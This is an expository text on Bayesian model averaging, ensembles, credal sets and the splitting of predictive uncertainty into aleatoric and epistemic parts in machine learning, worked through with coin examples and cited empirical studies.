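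Hoeting and colleagues split the patients at random into two halves, with 61 deaths in each. They fitted the models to one half and scored them on the other with an approximate log loss, for which lower is better. The score was 217.1 for averaging, 220.7 for the stepwise model and 221.6 for the most probable single model. Averaging scored 3.6 lower than the stepwise model, or 0.059 nats per death, which corresponds to probabilities about 6% higher under averaging.

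Each method also sorted the patients in the second half into low-, medium- and high-risk groups. The share of the high-risk group who died was 81% with averaging, 75% with the stepwise model and 72% with the most probable model. Of the 61 patients who died, averaging and the stepwise model each placed 43 in the high-risk group, but averaging also placed 10 survivors there and the stepwise model 14.

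In a comment printed with the article, the statistician David Draper calculated that each of these percentages has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. He called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA" (Bayesian model averaging). He expected many random splits to show a clear statistical difference, but thought the practical advantage would still be small. In his view, the gain is large mainly when there are few observations per predictor. The regression formula supports this view, because the advantage of averaging grows with leverage, whose mean is d/n. But that formula covers uncertainty about the weights of one model, whereas Hoeting and colleagues also averaged over different sets of predictors.

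Draper's comment raises another challenge using the article's second example, which predicts body fat from 13 body measurements in 251 people. The most probable model had 14% of the posterior probability and the ten most probable together had 57%, so it was unclear which measurements to use. Draper used all 13. His 90% prediction intervals contained 86.4% of new cases, which was better than any of the standard selection methods but no better than averaging. When he simulated a data set ten times as large, the coverage rose to 89.2%. With enough data, one model that includes all the candidate predictors can do nearly as well as an average of many smaller models, because it avoids the need to choose among them.

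### Do the rivals disappear with more data?

Draper's simulation suggests a general objection to the first premise. In a regular model, different parameters give different distributions, and the population risk rises in every direction from its minimum. With enough data, the posterior of such a model is close to a bell curve around the best parameters, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other models that remain plausible are so similar to the fitted one that discarding them loses little on inputs like those in the data, as with coin B.

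Neural networks are singular models rather than regular ones, which means that the set of best parameters can be a curve or a more complicated shape instead of a point. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of such models. For example, suppose a very small network predicts y as a·b·x, where a and b are its two weights, and the true slope is zero. Every pair of weights with a = 0 or b = 0 is then correct. These pairs form a cross, and no amount of data can distinguish one of them, such as (0, 1), from another, such as (1, 0).

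Suppose the data determine the slope to within 0.01, and both weights lie between −1 and 1. About 5.6% of weight pairs give a slope within that margin. In a regular model with two separate slopes, only 0.008% of pairs lie within 0.01 of the right one. The singular model has about 700 times as many near-optimal settings, and its posterior is not a bell curve around one point.

Watanabe showed that, if the class contains the true model, the excess log loss of the averaged prediction falls like λ/n. For a model with d parameters, λ is at most d/2, its value when the model is regular. In the small network, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A single fitted setting of the weights has the same leading rate as the averaged prediction in regular models, as in the normal example, but can do much worse in singular models.

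However, singularity shows only that the weights need not converge to one point, not that the remaining models make different predictions. All the remaining weight settings of the small network give almost the same predictions, so they count as one model if we compare predictions instead of weights. Watanabe's result also implies that the averaged prediction improves faster with more data than the number of weights suggests.

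Evidence that models disagree has to come from their predictions. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on more than a million pictures, and the copies still disagreed about some ordinary test pictures. The objection also fails for inputs outside the training range, where more data of the same kind may not help.

### A preference for simple models

If several models fit equally well, an analyst might be right to choose the simplest. On this view, the others are still in the near-optimal set, but nobody has reason to take them seriously.

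A preference for simplicity is a Bayesian prior, which changes the weights of competing models without removing any of them. Suppose someone gives a coin a 90% probability of being fair and a 10% probability of having two heads. After three tosses that all land heads, the posterior probability is 53% for the fair coin and 47% for the two-headed one. The fair coin is still more probable, but keeping only that model would raise the predicted probability of tails on the next toss from 26% to 50%. If the prior probability of a fair coin had been 99.9%, the posterior would still be above 99%, and discarding the other model would do little harm. The objection therefore succeeds when the preference is both strong and justified.

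Its proper strength is hard to determine, and more data may not help. Suppose one model of coin B fixes the chance of heads at 0.5, and another allows any chance from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. If both models start with equal probability, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses give odds of 25 to 1 in favour of the simple model. If the second model restricts the chance of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, the odds drop to 5 to 1. After a million tosses with half heads, the first odds would still be five times the second. Steel warns that model weights in Bayesian averaging are typically sensitive to the prior in this way, and that a larger sample does not remove the problem. Estimates within a given model are usually much more robust. The predictions for coin B hardly change, because both models put its chance of heads very near 0.5 after the tosses.

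Even if the procedure used to train neural networks may itself favour simple functions, that preference does not reduce the candidates to one. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained with the same procedure, and so had the same preference, yet they still disagreed.

### What the curvature at the minimum records

The third premise is that the selected model contains no record of the alternatives to it. But training finds a minimum of the empirical risk, and the shape of that minimum contains information about nearby models. Many of them fit the data almost as well if the risk is nearly flat around the minimum, while even close alternatives fit much worse if it rises steeply in every direction.

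For a coin that lands heads in half of n tosses, the second derivative of the total loss at the fitted value is 4n. Laplace's approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve whose variance is 1 divided by this number. For coin B, the standard deviation is 0.016, the same as for the exact posterior. For coin A, it is 0.35 instead of the exact 0.22, and 16% of the bell curve lies outside the possible range from 0 to 1. The approximation is crude after two tosses, but it still shows that A is much more uncertain than B. It requires the total loss, because the average loss has the same curvature for both coins. A user who has only the average loss must also know the number of tosses.

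The curvature of the posterior at one peak doesn't show whether there are other peaks far away. Suppose coin A comes from a factory that makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one with a chance of heads within about 0.01 of 0.25 and the other within about 0.01 of 0.75. One head and one tail fit both kinds equally well, so the posterior has two narrow peaks of the same height. A learner who keeps only the peak at 0.75 will see that it is steep on both sides and be almost certain that the next toss has a 75% chance of landing heads, whereas averaging over both peaks gives 50%.

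A network with a million weights has about 500 billion distinct second derivatives, so users have to approximate them. In a singular model, some of the derivatives are zero. For the small network with weights (0, 1), the risk is flat in the direction of b, so the bell curve would be infinitely wide in that direction. Still, keeping one model doesn't have to mean discarding every record of its rivals, because a fitted model stored with its curvature retains part of the information said to be lost.

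### One network that gives averaged predictions

A single set of weights can represent more than one hypothesis about the data. Suppose someone trains a network to predict a coin's next toss from its tosses so far, using records from many coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under log loss, the best possible model returns the true probability of heads given the record. After k heads in n tosses, this is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the average of the possible chances of heads, weighted by how probable each is given the record.

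Training has still selected one model with fixed weights. But after three heads, that model gives tails a probability of 1/5, exactly as a Bayesian who kept every candidate would. The models that training discarded were other ways of turning records into forecasts. Selecting one network doesn't discard the uncertainty about a particular coin, because the network has learned to calculate that uncertainty. Similarly, someone could train one network to reproduce the average output of many. The third premise is therefore false of some fitted models, and anyone who uses the argument has to state which hypotheses were discarded.

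Even perfect forecasts of single outcomes do not determine the joint probability, which is the probability that several outcomes occur together. The averaged prediction for heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coin A and coin B. For two heads in a row, it is 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, because a first head from coin A makes a second more likely.

A user can still get the probability of ten heads from the network trained on coin records by adding imagined tosses to the record. For coin A, the network gives the first head a probability of 2/4. With that head added, it gives the second 3/5, and so on up to 11/13 for the tenth. The product of these ten probabilities is 1/26, which is the correct averaged probability.

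A network that takes one photograph and returns the probability of a disease gives its user no such option. Suppose it gives two patients a probability of 0.5 each. The probability that both are ill could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and multiplying the two forecasts to get 0.25 is right only if the outcomes are independent. If both photographs come from an unfamiliar camera, the forecasts may share one unknown error, just as ten tosses of coin A share one unknown chance of heads. To calculate the joint probability, the user would need the rival models or some other record of how the predictions for the two patients vary together.

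### When nobody needs the record

Many uses need no such calculation, so the fourth premise is false for them. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. A machine that sorts letters by postcode has to identify each digit, which is much easier than learning a full posterior over ways of reading handwriting. If all misreadings are equally bad and the machine never passes a letter to a person, it needs only the most probable digit for each image.

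In their reply to Draper, Hoeting and colleagues note that the real decision is often what action to take, rather than which statistical model to choose. A doctor choosing a treatment, for example, can compare the expected benefit of each treatment, averaged over the models. Keeping a record of the models also helps in deciding whether to gather more data. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems would be safer if they considered several plausible models before acting.

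### When every candidate is wrong

The alternative to selection can fail too. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two models, one with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with a 0.7 chance, and gives them equal prior probability. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same factor, so a lead of six heads makes the odds 161 to 1. After 1,000 tosses, there is an 87% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least six, so the learner will probably be almost certain of one of two wrong answers.

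The averaged prediction is then close to 0.3 or 0.7, and its excess loss is 0.126 bits per toss, the same as the better-fitting candidate's. Equal weights would have given the correct probability, 0.5. Posterior weights tend to favour the candidate that fits best on its own, even when a combination of candidates would predict better.

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the list of candidates is complete and M-open if it is not. According to Sroka and colleagues, the basic principles of Bayesian averaging also apply to M-open problems, and accounting for model uncertainty may be even more important there because more is unknown. The coin example supports only the second claim, because the learner has more reason to be uncertain but the posterior weights reflect almost none of that uncertainty.

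Experience with real data also gives reason for caution. Dormann (2018), in a review of model averaging, finds that estimated weights do not always outperform equal weights, because estimating them adds uncertainty. Estimated weights are typically better when many of the models are inadequate, since equal weights would give those models too much influence. The review also finds that confidence intervals for averaged predictions usually contain the true value less often than they should.

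These failures count against one way of weighting the rival models, but they don't make selecting a single model any better. Neither 0.3 nor 0.7 matches the share of heads. A learner who kept only 0.7 can still notice the mismatch, but needs both models to try weighting them equally.

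## Methods that keep more than one model

A neural network with a million weights has too many near-optimal settings to list, so practical methods keep a sample or a summary of them. The methods differ in which of these settings they can find and in how much compute and memory they need for training, storage and prediction.

### Summaries of the region around one model

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution over the weights of an ordinary fitted network, based on the curvature of the loss around them. To make a prediction, the user draws several sets of weights from this distribution, runs the network with each set and averages the outputs.

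The version that needs the least computation keeps one second derivative per weight and ignores how changes in different weights offset one another, so it can seriously understate uncertainty. In the example of two features with a correlation of 0.99, the data left the difference between the weights uncertain. The standard error of a was about 0.7 after 100 examples, but this version gives 0.07.

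Variational inference also replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q, but learns it during training. A common choice gives each weight its own normal distribution, with a mean and a width to learn. This doubles the storage, and in the example it gives the same 0.07. Training looks for the q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. Nobody needs to know the posterior to do this. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, explain that it is enough to minimise the free energy:

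n · E_q[R_emp(h)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the total log loss in nats, averaged over q, and the second is the divergence of q from the prior. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is reached when q is the posterior.

A restricted q can miss a large part of the posterior. For the factory whose coins have a chance of heads near 0.25 or near 0.75, suppose each of the two posterior peaks is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. Variational inference then fits just one of them, because a q that matches only one peak has a divergence of 1 bit, while a bell curve centred on 0.5 and wide enough to cover both has a divergence of about 180 bits. The wide curve's divergence is so large because it gives most of its probability to values that the posterior practically excludes.

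Dropout needs even fewer resources, since only one network has to be stored. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Users normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that they leave it on. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, then averages the outputs and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Each run uses a different thinned copy of the stored network as its model.

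### Sampling and separate training

Monte Carlo methods draw weights from the posterior without assuming a shape for it. The simplest version that Simeone and Romano describe, the Langevin algorithm, repeats one update:

w ← w + η ∇ log p(w | D) + √(2η) ξ

Here w stands for the weights, η is a small step size and ξ is fresh random noise. The noise keeps the weights moving when they would otherwise climb to a peak of the posterior and stop. Over a long enough run with small enough steps, they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The user saves the weights at intervals and averages the predictions of the saved networks.

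The required run can be impossibly long. In practice, a run that starts at one of the factory coin's two peaks will never reach the other, because the posterior halfway between them is more than 10¹³⁰ times lower than at the peaks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) travels further between samples. It gives the weights a random push, simulates their motion like that of a particle sliding over a landscape, and accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation.

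Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. The developer trains several networks in the ordinary way from different random starts and averages their predictions equally. Computation and memory use rise in proportion to the number of networks. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), in the original experiments, performance improved significantly with five networks and little more beyond ten.

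An ensemble cannot show how uncertain an estimate of a coin's bias is, because every training run returns the same estimate, the observed share of heads. Networks in an ensemble disagree because their training runs reach different minima, and a shortage of data affects this disagreement only indirectly. If each member were trained on a random resample of the flips, the coin estimates would vary, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for A and 0.016 for B. But resampling can make networks' predictions worse, because each member is then trained on fewer distinct examples.

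### Searching for every near-optimal model

When a model class is small, an algorithm can find every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the best. CorelsEnum, by Mata and colleagues, does this for rule lists. It starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time up to the maximum length, then backs up to try the next rule. Later rules cannot change the predictions of earlier ones, so errors already made remain as the list grows. If the best list makes 350 errors in 1,000 cases and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, a search can abandon any partial list that has already made more than 360.

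On the COMPAS data, CorelsEnum took about 1,000 seconds to find all 23,354 lists of at most three rules with accuracy within 15 percentage points of the best. An earlier method, which finds the best list, bans one of its conditions and searches again, had found only 40 when it reached its 6,000-second time limit. But any such search soon becomes impractical as the lists get longer. With 100 possible conditions and two outcomes, there are up to 80,000 lists of three rules and 640 billion of six.

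In 2022, Xin and colleagues produced a complete list of near-optimal sparse decision trees, which have few branches. Their algorithm skips large parts of the search space that provably contain no near-optimal tree.

Nobody can do this for neural networks, so the usual substitute is to train many times and discard any network whose loss exceeds the tolerance. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes removing or rescaling the weights of one trained network at random, measuring the loss of each altered network, and keeping those within the tolerance. The paper reports that this is 20 to 5,000 times faster than methods such as retraining. Ordinary dropout at prediction time doesn't check the loss, so it also counts altered networks that fit the data badly.

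Random alterations can still miss the most important alternative models. Suppose we multiply each of the weights (0.5, 0.5) from the two-feature example by an independent random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. About two thirds of the altered models stay within the tolerance of 0.02. At the input (1, −1), their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.14, but predictions across the full near-optimal set range from −2 to 2. The only large change that still fits the data moves the two weights in opposite directions, and independent changes rarely move them far that way.

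### Networks that output the average directly

The network trained on the records of many coins was a small prior-fitted network. To train one, a developer draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate an artificial data set, hides one outcome and has the network predict it from the rest. With enough artificial data sets, the network's forecasts approach the averaged prediction under that prior. A user then gives the network a real data set and a new input, and it returns a forecast in one pass with no further training.

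The developer does almost all the work, but also chooses the prior. A network trained on coins of every possible bias applies that prior even to a coin from the user's pocket.

A user can reconstruct rival models from such a network's forecasts, even though the network keeps none. Simeone and Romano describe a procedure for this called the martingale posterior. The user draws an imaginary next outcome from the forecast, adds it to the data, gets a new forecast, and continues until the record is long. Fitting a model to this extended record gives one rival, and repeating the whole procedure gives many. For coin A, with forecasts of (k + 1)/(n + 2), the share of heads in a very long record follows a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is exactly the posterior under the uniform prior.

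The table compares the methods for neural networks, where k is the number of samples or members. For variational inference, dropout and ensembles, the storage and prediction costs come from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

| Method | Storage | Training | Each prediction | Rivals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | one network and its curvature | one run, plus the curvature | k passes | one bell curve |
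| Variational inference | twice one network | one modified run | k passes | usually one bell curve |
| Dropout | one network | one run | k passes | thinned copies of one network |
| Monte Carlo sampling | k networks | one or more very long runs | k passes | whatever the runs visit |
| Deep ensemble | k networks | k runs | k passes | k separate solutions |
| Prior-fitted network | one network and the user's data | one long run on artificial data | one pass | none kept, but forecasts imply them |

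A network with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an ensemble of five such networks takes up 70. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) still consider ensembles impractical for large models and real-time use because of these memory requirements.

### Nearby and distant rivals

Training several networks separately takes more computation than sampling variants around one trained network, but it produces more varied predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The separately trained networks had almost unrelated weights, and their predictions differed more than those of the variants.

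The contrast was large on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Fort and colleagues drew five networks by each method and measured how much their predictions diverged. The divergence was 0.384 for separate training runs, 0.155 for random steps away from one network, 0.087 for a Gaussian that captured the main correlations between weights, and 0.034 for a Gaussian with independent weights. They derived the Gaussians from the movement of the weights late in training, not from the curvature of the loss, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the Laplace approximation.

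Researchers say that separately trained networks lie in different basins, or regions of low loss, because the loss rises along a straight line between them. Curved paths of low loss can still connect them. Fort and colleagues followed one such path and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that runs that share the first part of training and then diverge can end in the same basin. Developers of large models often train one network at great expense and then adjust copies of it for particular tasks. An ensemble of such copies may therefore be less varied than one whose members were each trained from scratch.

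### Tests on distorted pictures

More varied predictions are useful only if their average is better. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to see whether confidence fell along with accuracy. Calibration error measures this by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both.

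Their comparison included temperature scaling, which keeps one network and makes all its probabilities more or less extreme by an amount tuned on ordinary held-out data. These are the results for CIFAR-10 across all the distortions:

| Method | Median Brier score | Median calibration error | Upper-quartile calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
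| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score, and its calibration advantage was clearest in the hardest cases to calibrate. Five members provided most of the gain. Temperature scaling worked well on mildly distorted images but much less well on badly distorted ones, which need a larger correction than ordinary images do.

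Ensembles were not the best method in every test. Variational inference was best on heavily rotated or shifted handwritten digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones. On online advertising data, dropout overtook the ensemble when the corruption was severe. In a test that mixed DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

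### How close the methods come to the posterior

A good score does not show that a method approximates the posterior well. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, therefore ran HMC on 512 specialised processors to get the best available sample of it. Their CIFAR-10 experiment took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. It produced 240 networks from each of three independent runs, which they used as a reference for cheaper methods:

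| Method | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Same answer as HMC, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |

The 94.0% for HMC is the agreement between one run and the other two. Ensembles, often considered non-Bayesian, matched HMC more often than variational inference did. On distorted images, however, HMC was no more accurate than a single network, and approximating the posterior more closely had made the predictions less robust.

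The two-feature example suggests part of an explanation. If the correlation is exactly 1, a Bayesian's distribution over a stays at the prior, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single fitted model might have a = 0. Suppose the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. At the input (1, −1), if the true a is 0, the excess loss is 0 nats for the single model and 0.40 for the averaged prediction. If the true a is 1, the excess losses are 2 and 0.80. Averaging reduces the loss when the single model's default is far enough from the truth, but increases it when the default is right. Distortions such as blur leave the object unchanged, so a network that ignores them has the right default. But this example explains only HMC's higher log loss, not its lower accuracy.

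Izmailov and colleagues recovered much of the lost robustness by sharpening the posterior, so that it concentrates on the best-fitting weights. Simeone and Romano present a related adjustment, in which the learner raises the probability of the data to a power λ before applying Bayes' rule. Values of λ below 1 flatten the posterior and make the learner more cautious. For the fair coin whose only candidate models were 0.3 and 0.7, a lead of six heads gave odds of 161 to 1 in favor of 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the odds are 1.7 to 1. The adjustment can help when every candidate is wrong, but the learner has to choose λ as well as a prior.

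HMC may not have captured the whole posterior. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the standard check showed little sign that the three runs were sampling different distributions, although some of the weights clearly differed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later tested the same runs on distorted pictures and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8%, noticeably more than it varied within each run. Agreement on ordinary pictures had hidden this difference, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50.

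### One larger network instead of several

An ensemble also uses more computation than one of its members, so a fair comparison would give a single network more computation too. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks and found no improvement under moderate or strong distortion. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) instead compared an ensemble with a larger single network that performed as well on ordinary pictures, to test whether the ensemble was still better on unfamiliar ones.

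An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on a newer, harder one. Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with many designs and several kinds of unfamiliar data, and found that both ensembles and single networks did about as well as their performance on ordinary data predicted.

The ensemble and the wider network tended to improve on the same pictures. Abe and colleagues compared the gain from averaging with the gain from the wider network on each picture, and found a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test and 0.76 on the harder one. Under squared loss, the gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' forecasts, so averaging helps most where the members disagree most.

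These results weaken but do not eliminate the case for ensembles as a source of better forecasts. Abe and colleagues accept that a suitable larger network can be hard to train, while an ensemble reliably improves almost any network. Their tests also score each picture separately, so they do not measure how errors on different pictures are correlated. A user would need the individual members' predictions to calculate that, and a larger network that matches the ensemble's average does not provide them.

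### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce an ensemble's predictions in a single forward pass. The developer runs many inputs through the ensemble and trains the student on the outputs. In the simplest version, the target for each input is the ensemble's average prediction. The student that minimizes log loss reproduces that average, so it matches the ensemble's accuracy and calibration on inputs like those it was trained on.

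Training a student model on the average of an ensemble's predictions discards the ensemble members' disagreement. The student's target is 0.5 whether two members both give a patient a 50% chance of illness or one gives 10% and the other 90%.

A developer can preserve the members' disagreement by training the student to predict the spread of their forecasts as well as the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the student can output the two parameters of a Beta distribution, and training adjusts them to make the members' separate forecasts as probable as possible. This student could return Beta(2, 2) for coin A and Beta(501, 501) for coin B, whereas a student that learned only the mean would return 0.5 for both.

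Even then, the student doesn't record how the forecasts for different cases are linked. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and each forecasts the chance of illness for patients A and B. In one ensemble, the first member gives both patients 10% and the second gives both 90%. In another, the first member gives A 10% and B 90%, and the second gives the reverse. Both ensembles have the same mean and spread for each patient. But the probability that both patients are ill, averaged over the members, is 41% in the first ensemble and 9% in the second. To preserve this difference, the student needs a separate output for each member, in a fixed order.

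The student also has to generalise, because it learns the ensemble's disagreement only on the inputs the developer chose. On very different inputs, where the original members were most useful, the student's estimate of that disagreement is one network's extrapolation.

### Credal sets and the Bayesian reply

Like Senge and colleagues, Manchingal and colleagues argue that averaging over models hides epistemic uncertainty, as the shared forecast of 0.5 does for coins A and B. This objection is stronger than the view taken so far, that the average is a good summary that sometimes leaves out too much. Manchingal and colleagues want learners to output a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out.

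For the coins, one way to build such a set is to use many priors, each worth two imaginary tosses but with a different split between heads and tails. The uniform prior, with one of each, is in the middle. After k heads in n tosses, the averaged predictions for heads range from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0.25 to 0.75 for coin A, 0.499 to 0.501 for coin B, and 0 to 1 for a coin that nobody has tossed.

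Neural networks can also produce credal sets. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops a network that assigns belief to groups of classes as well as to single ones. If it assigns 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "cat or fox", the probability of a cat can be anything from 0.6 to 1. A user who needs one number can split the 0.4 equally between cat and fox, which gives 0.8 for cat.

A Bayesian can reply that the state of belief is the whole posterior, and that the average is only one summary of it. The posteriors for A and B are very different, though both average 0.5. Reporting only this average discards the difference, a step that Bayes' rule does not require.

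This reply answers the complaint about A and B, but it does not fully answer a second complaint, that a prior expresses definite beliefs where there is no evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might take a uniform prior over its chance of heads, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. They could equally take a uniform prior over the chance of two heads in a row, which gives heads on one toss a probability of 2/3. Manchingal and colleagues mistakenly name Jeffreys' prior as an example of this problem. Harold Jeffreys designed it to give the same beliefs under either description, but it is still only one of several priors that a person with no evidence might defend.

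Credal sets also depend on an arbitrary choice, which is how many imaginary tosses each prior is worth. Raising that number from two to ten widens the range for coin A from 0.25–0.75 to 0.08–0.92. Bayesians can also put a prior over priors, and Manchingal and colleagues concede that this might solve some of the problems they raise, though it would take a lot of computation. They want to generalise Bayesian methods rather than abandon them.

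They also report that networks with credal sets and similar outputs beat Bayesian networks and ensembles at detecting unfamiliar pictures, and have high accuracy and good calibration on CIFAR-10. The evidence comes from advocates of the approach, who developed several of the winning methods. Accuracy and calibration error require a single forecast for each picture, so good scores on them do not show that the set itself was useful.

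A credal set makes decisions harder, because an action no longer has one expected value. Suppose a bet pays £1 if a coin lands heads and costs 80p if it lands tails. If the probability of heads is 0.5, the expected gain is 10p, and a Bayesian who wants to maximise it accepts the bet on either coin. With the credal sets above, the expected gain is about 10p for coin B, but for coin A it lies anywhere between a loss of 35p and a gain of 55p. A cautious decision-maker, who judges each action by its worst expected value, accepts the bet on B and declines the bet on A. A more permissive rule excludes an action only if another is better under every distribution in the set. For coin A, this rule allows both accepting and declining, so the decision-maker needs some other reason to choose.

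A cautious decision rule can lead someone to turn down a certain gain. Suppose the same bet is offered on tails for the same toss of coin A. Its worst expected value is also a loss of 35p, so a cautious person who considers the two bets one at a time declines both. Together they cost 80p and pay £1 whichever way the coin lands, a certain gain of 20p, so a cautious person who considers them as a pair accepts. To use a credal set well, people therefore have to choose a decision rule and work out which decisions to consider together.

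## Splitting predictive uncertainty into two numbers, and whether the split works

Few users have time to inspect a whole posterior, ensemble or credal set for every prediction. Many methods therefore reduce the candidate models' forecasts to two numbers, an aleatoric estimate and an epistemic estimate, which add up exactly to the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. This does not guarantee that either number measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

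### The entropy split and the variance split

Suppose several candidate models each give a probability distribution for the same outcome. Model m gives pₘ, and the weighted average of these distributions is p̄. If model m is true and someone forecasts with p̄, the expected log loss is

E[−log₂ p̄(y)] = H(pₘ) + KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

This is the earlier formula for log loss, with KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now average both sides over the models. Outcomes drawn from a randomly chosen model follow p̄, so the left side becomes the entropy of p̄:

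H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + average of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The average entropy is the aleatoric estimate, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was true. The average divergence is the epistemic estimate. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the identity of the true model, and is zero when all the models agree.

For squared loss, the law of total variance gives a similar split. The unknown model takes the place of the missing feature in the earlier example of the drawer of coins:

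Var(y) = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

Under the uniform prior, the two coins give these figures:

| | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.842 | 0.9993 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.158 | 0.0007 |
| Variance of the averaged prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.20 | 0.24975 |
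| Epistemic estimate | 0.05 | 0.00025 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both coins, but the split distinguishes them. It also separates cases in an ensemble of two networks. If both give a patient a 50% chance of illness, the whole 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the aleatoric estimate is 0.47 bits and the epistemic estimate is 0.53 bits. When the outcome is a number, each network usually outputs a mean and a noise variance. The aleatoric estimate is then the average of the noise variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the means.

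The two splits can rank cases differently. Suppose two networks give one patient chances of illness of 0% and 10%, and another patient 44% and 56%. Under the variance split, the second patient has the larger epistemic estimate, 0.0036 against 0.0025. Under the entropy split, the first patient has the larger estimate, 0.052 bits against 0.010, because log loss is far more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

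The parts also add up as variances but not as standard deviations. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with noise variance 1, a forecast based on a single measurement has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The width of a prediction interval depends on the standard deviation, which is about 1.41, whereas adding the two parts' standard deviations would give 2. The ICLR blog post cites Gruber and colleagues for the same point about prediction intervals in linear regression.

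### An estimate of noise that changes with the data

Coin A's aleatoric estimate of 0.842 bits is the average entropy of all the coins that A might be, not the entropy of A itself. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the true value can be higher or lower than such an average. Coin A's entropy is 1 bit if it is fair and 0.47 bits if it favours one side nine to one.

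The estimate also moves as data arrive. These are the figures for a fair coin that lands heads in exactly half of its tosses:

| Tosses | Aleatoric estimate (bits) | Epistemic estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.842 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.9930 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

The aleatoric estimate rises by more than a third, although the coin's true entropy stays at 1 bit. A single average does not show how uncertain the learner is about the noise.

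### A coin with two heads or two tails

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a learner assigns probability 1/2 to each possibility. The next toss is certain under either one, so the aleatoric estimate is 0 and the epistemic estimate is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A learner with a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads has an epistemic estimate of only 0.28 bits.

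Wimmer and colleagues find this ranking wrong. The uniform prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, while the other learner has ruled out every coin except two. They propose a list of properties, or axioms, that a measure of uncertainty should have. Three of them matter here:

- Epistemic uncertainty is highest when the learner's belief is uniform.
- It does not fall when a belief spreads out around the same mean. In a stricter version, it always rises.
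- It stays the same when a belief moves to a different mean without changing its spread.

Mutual information violates the first axiom, as the two learners show. It also violates the third. Forecasts of 0% and 10% are as far apart as forecasts of 45% and 55%, but the mutual information is 0.052 bits for the first pair and 0.007 bits for the second.

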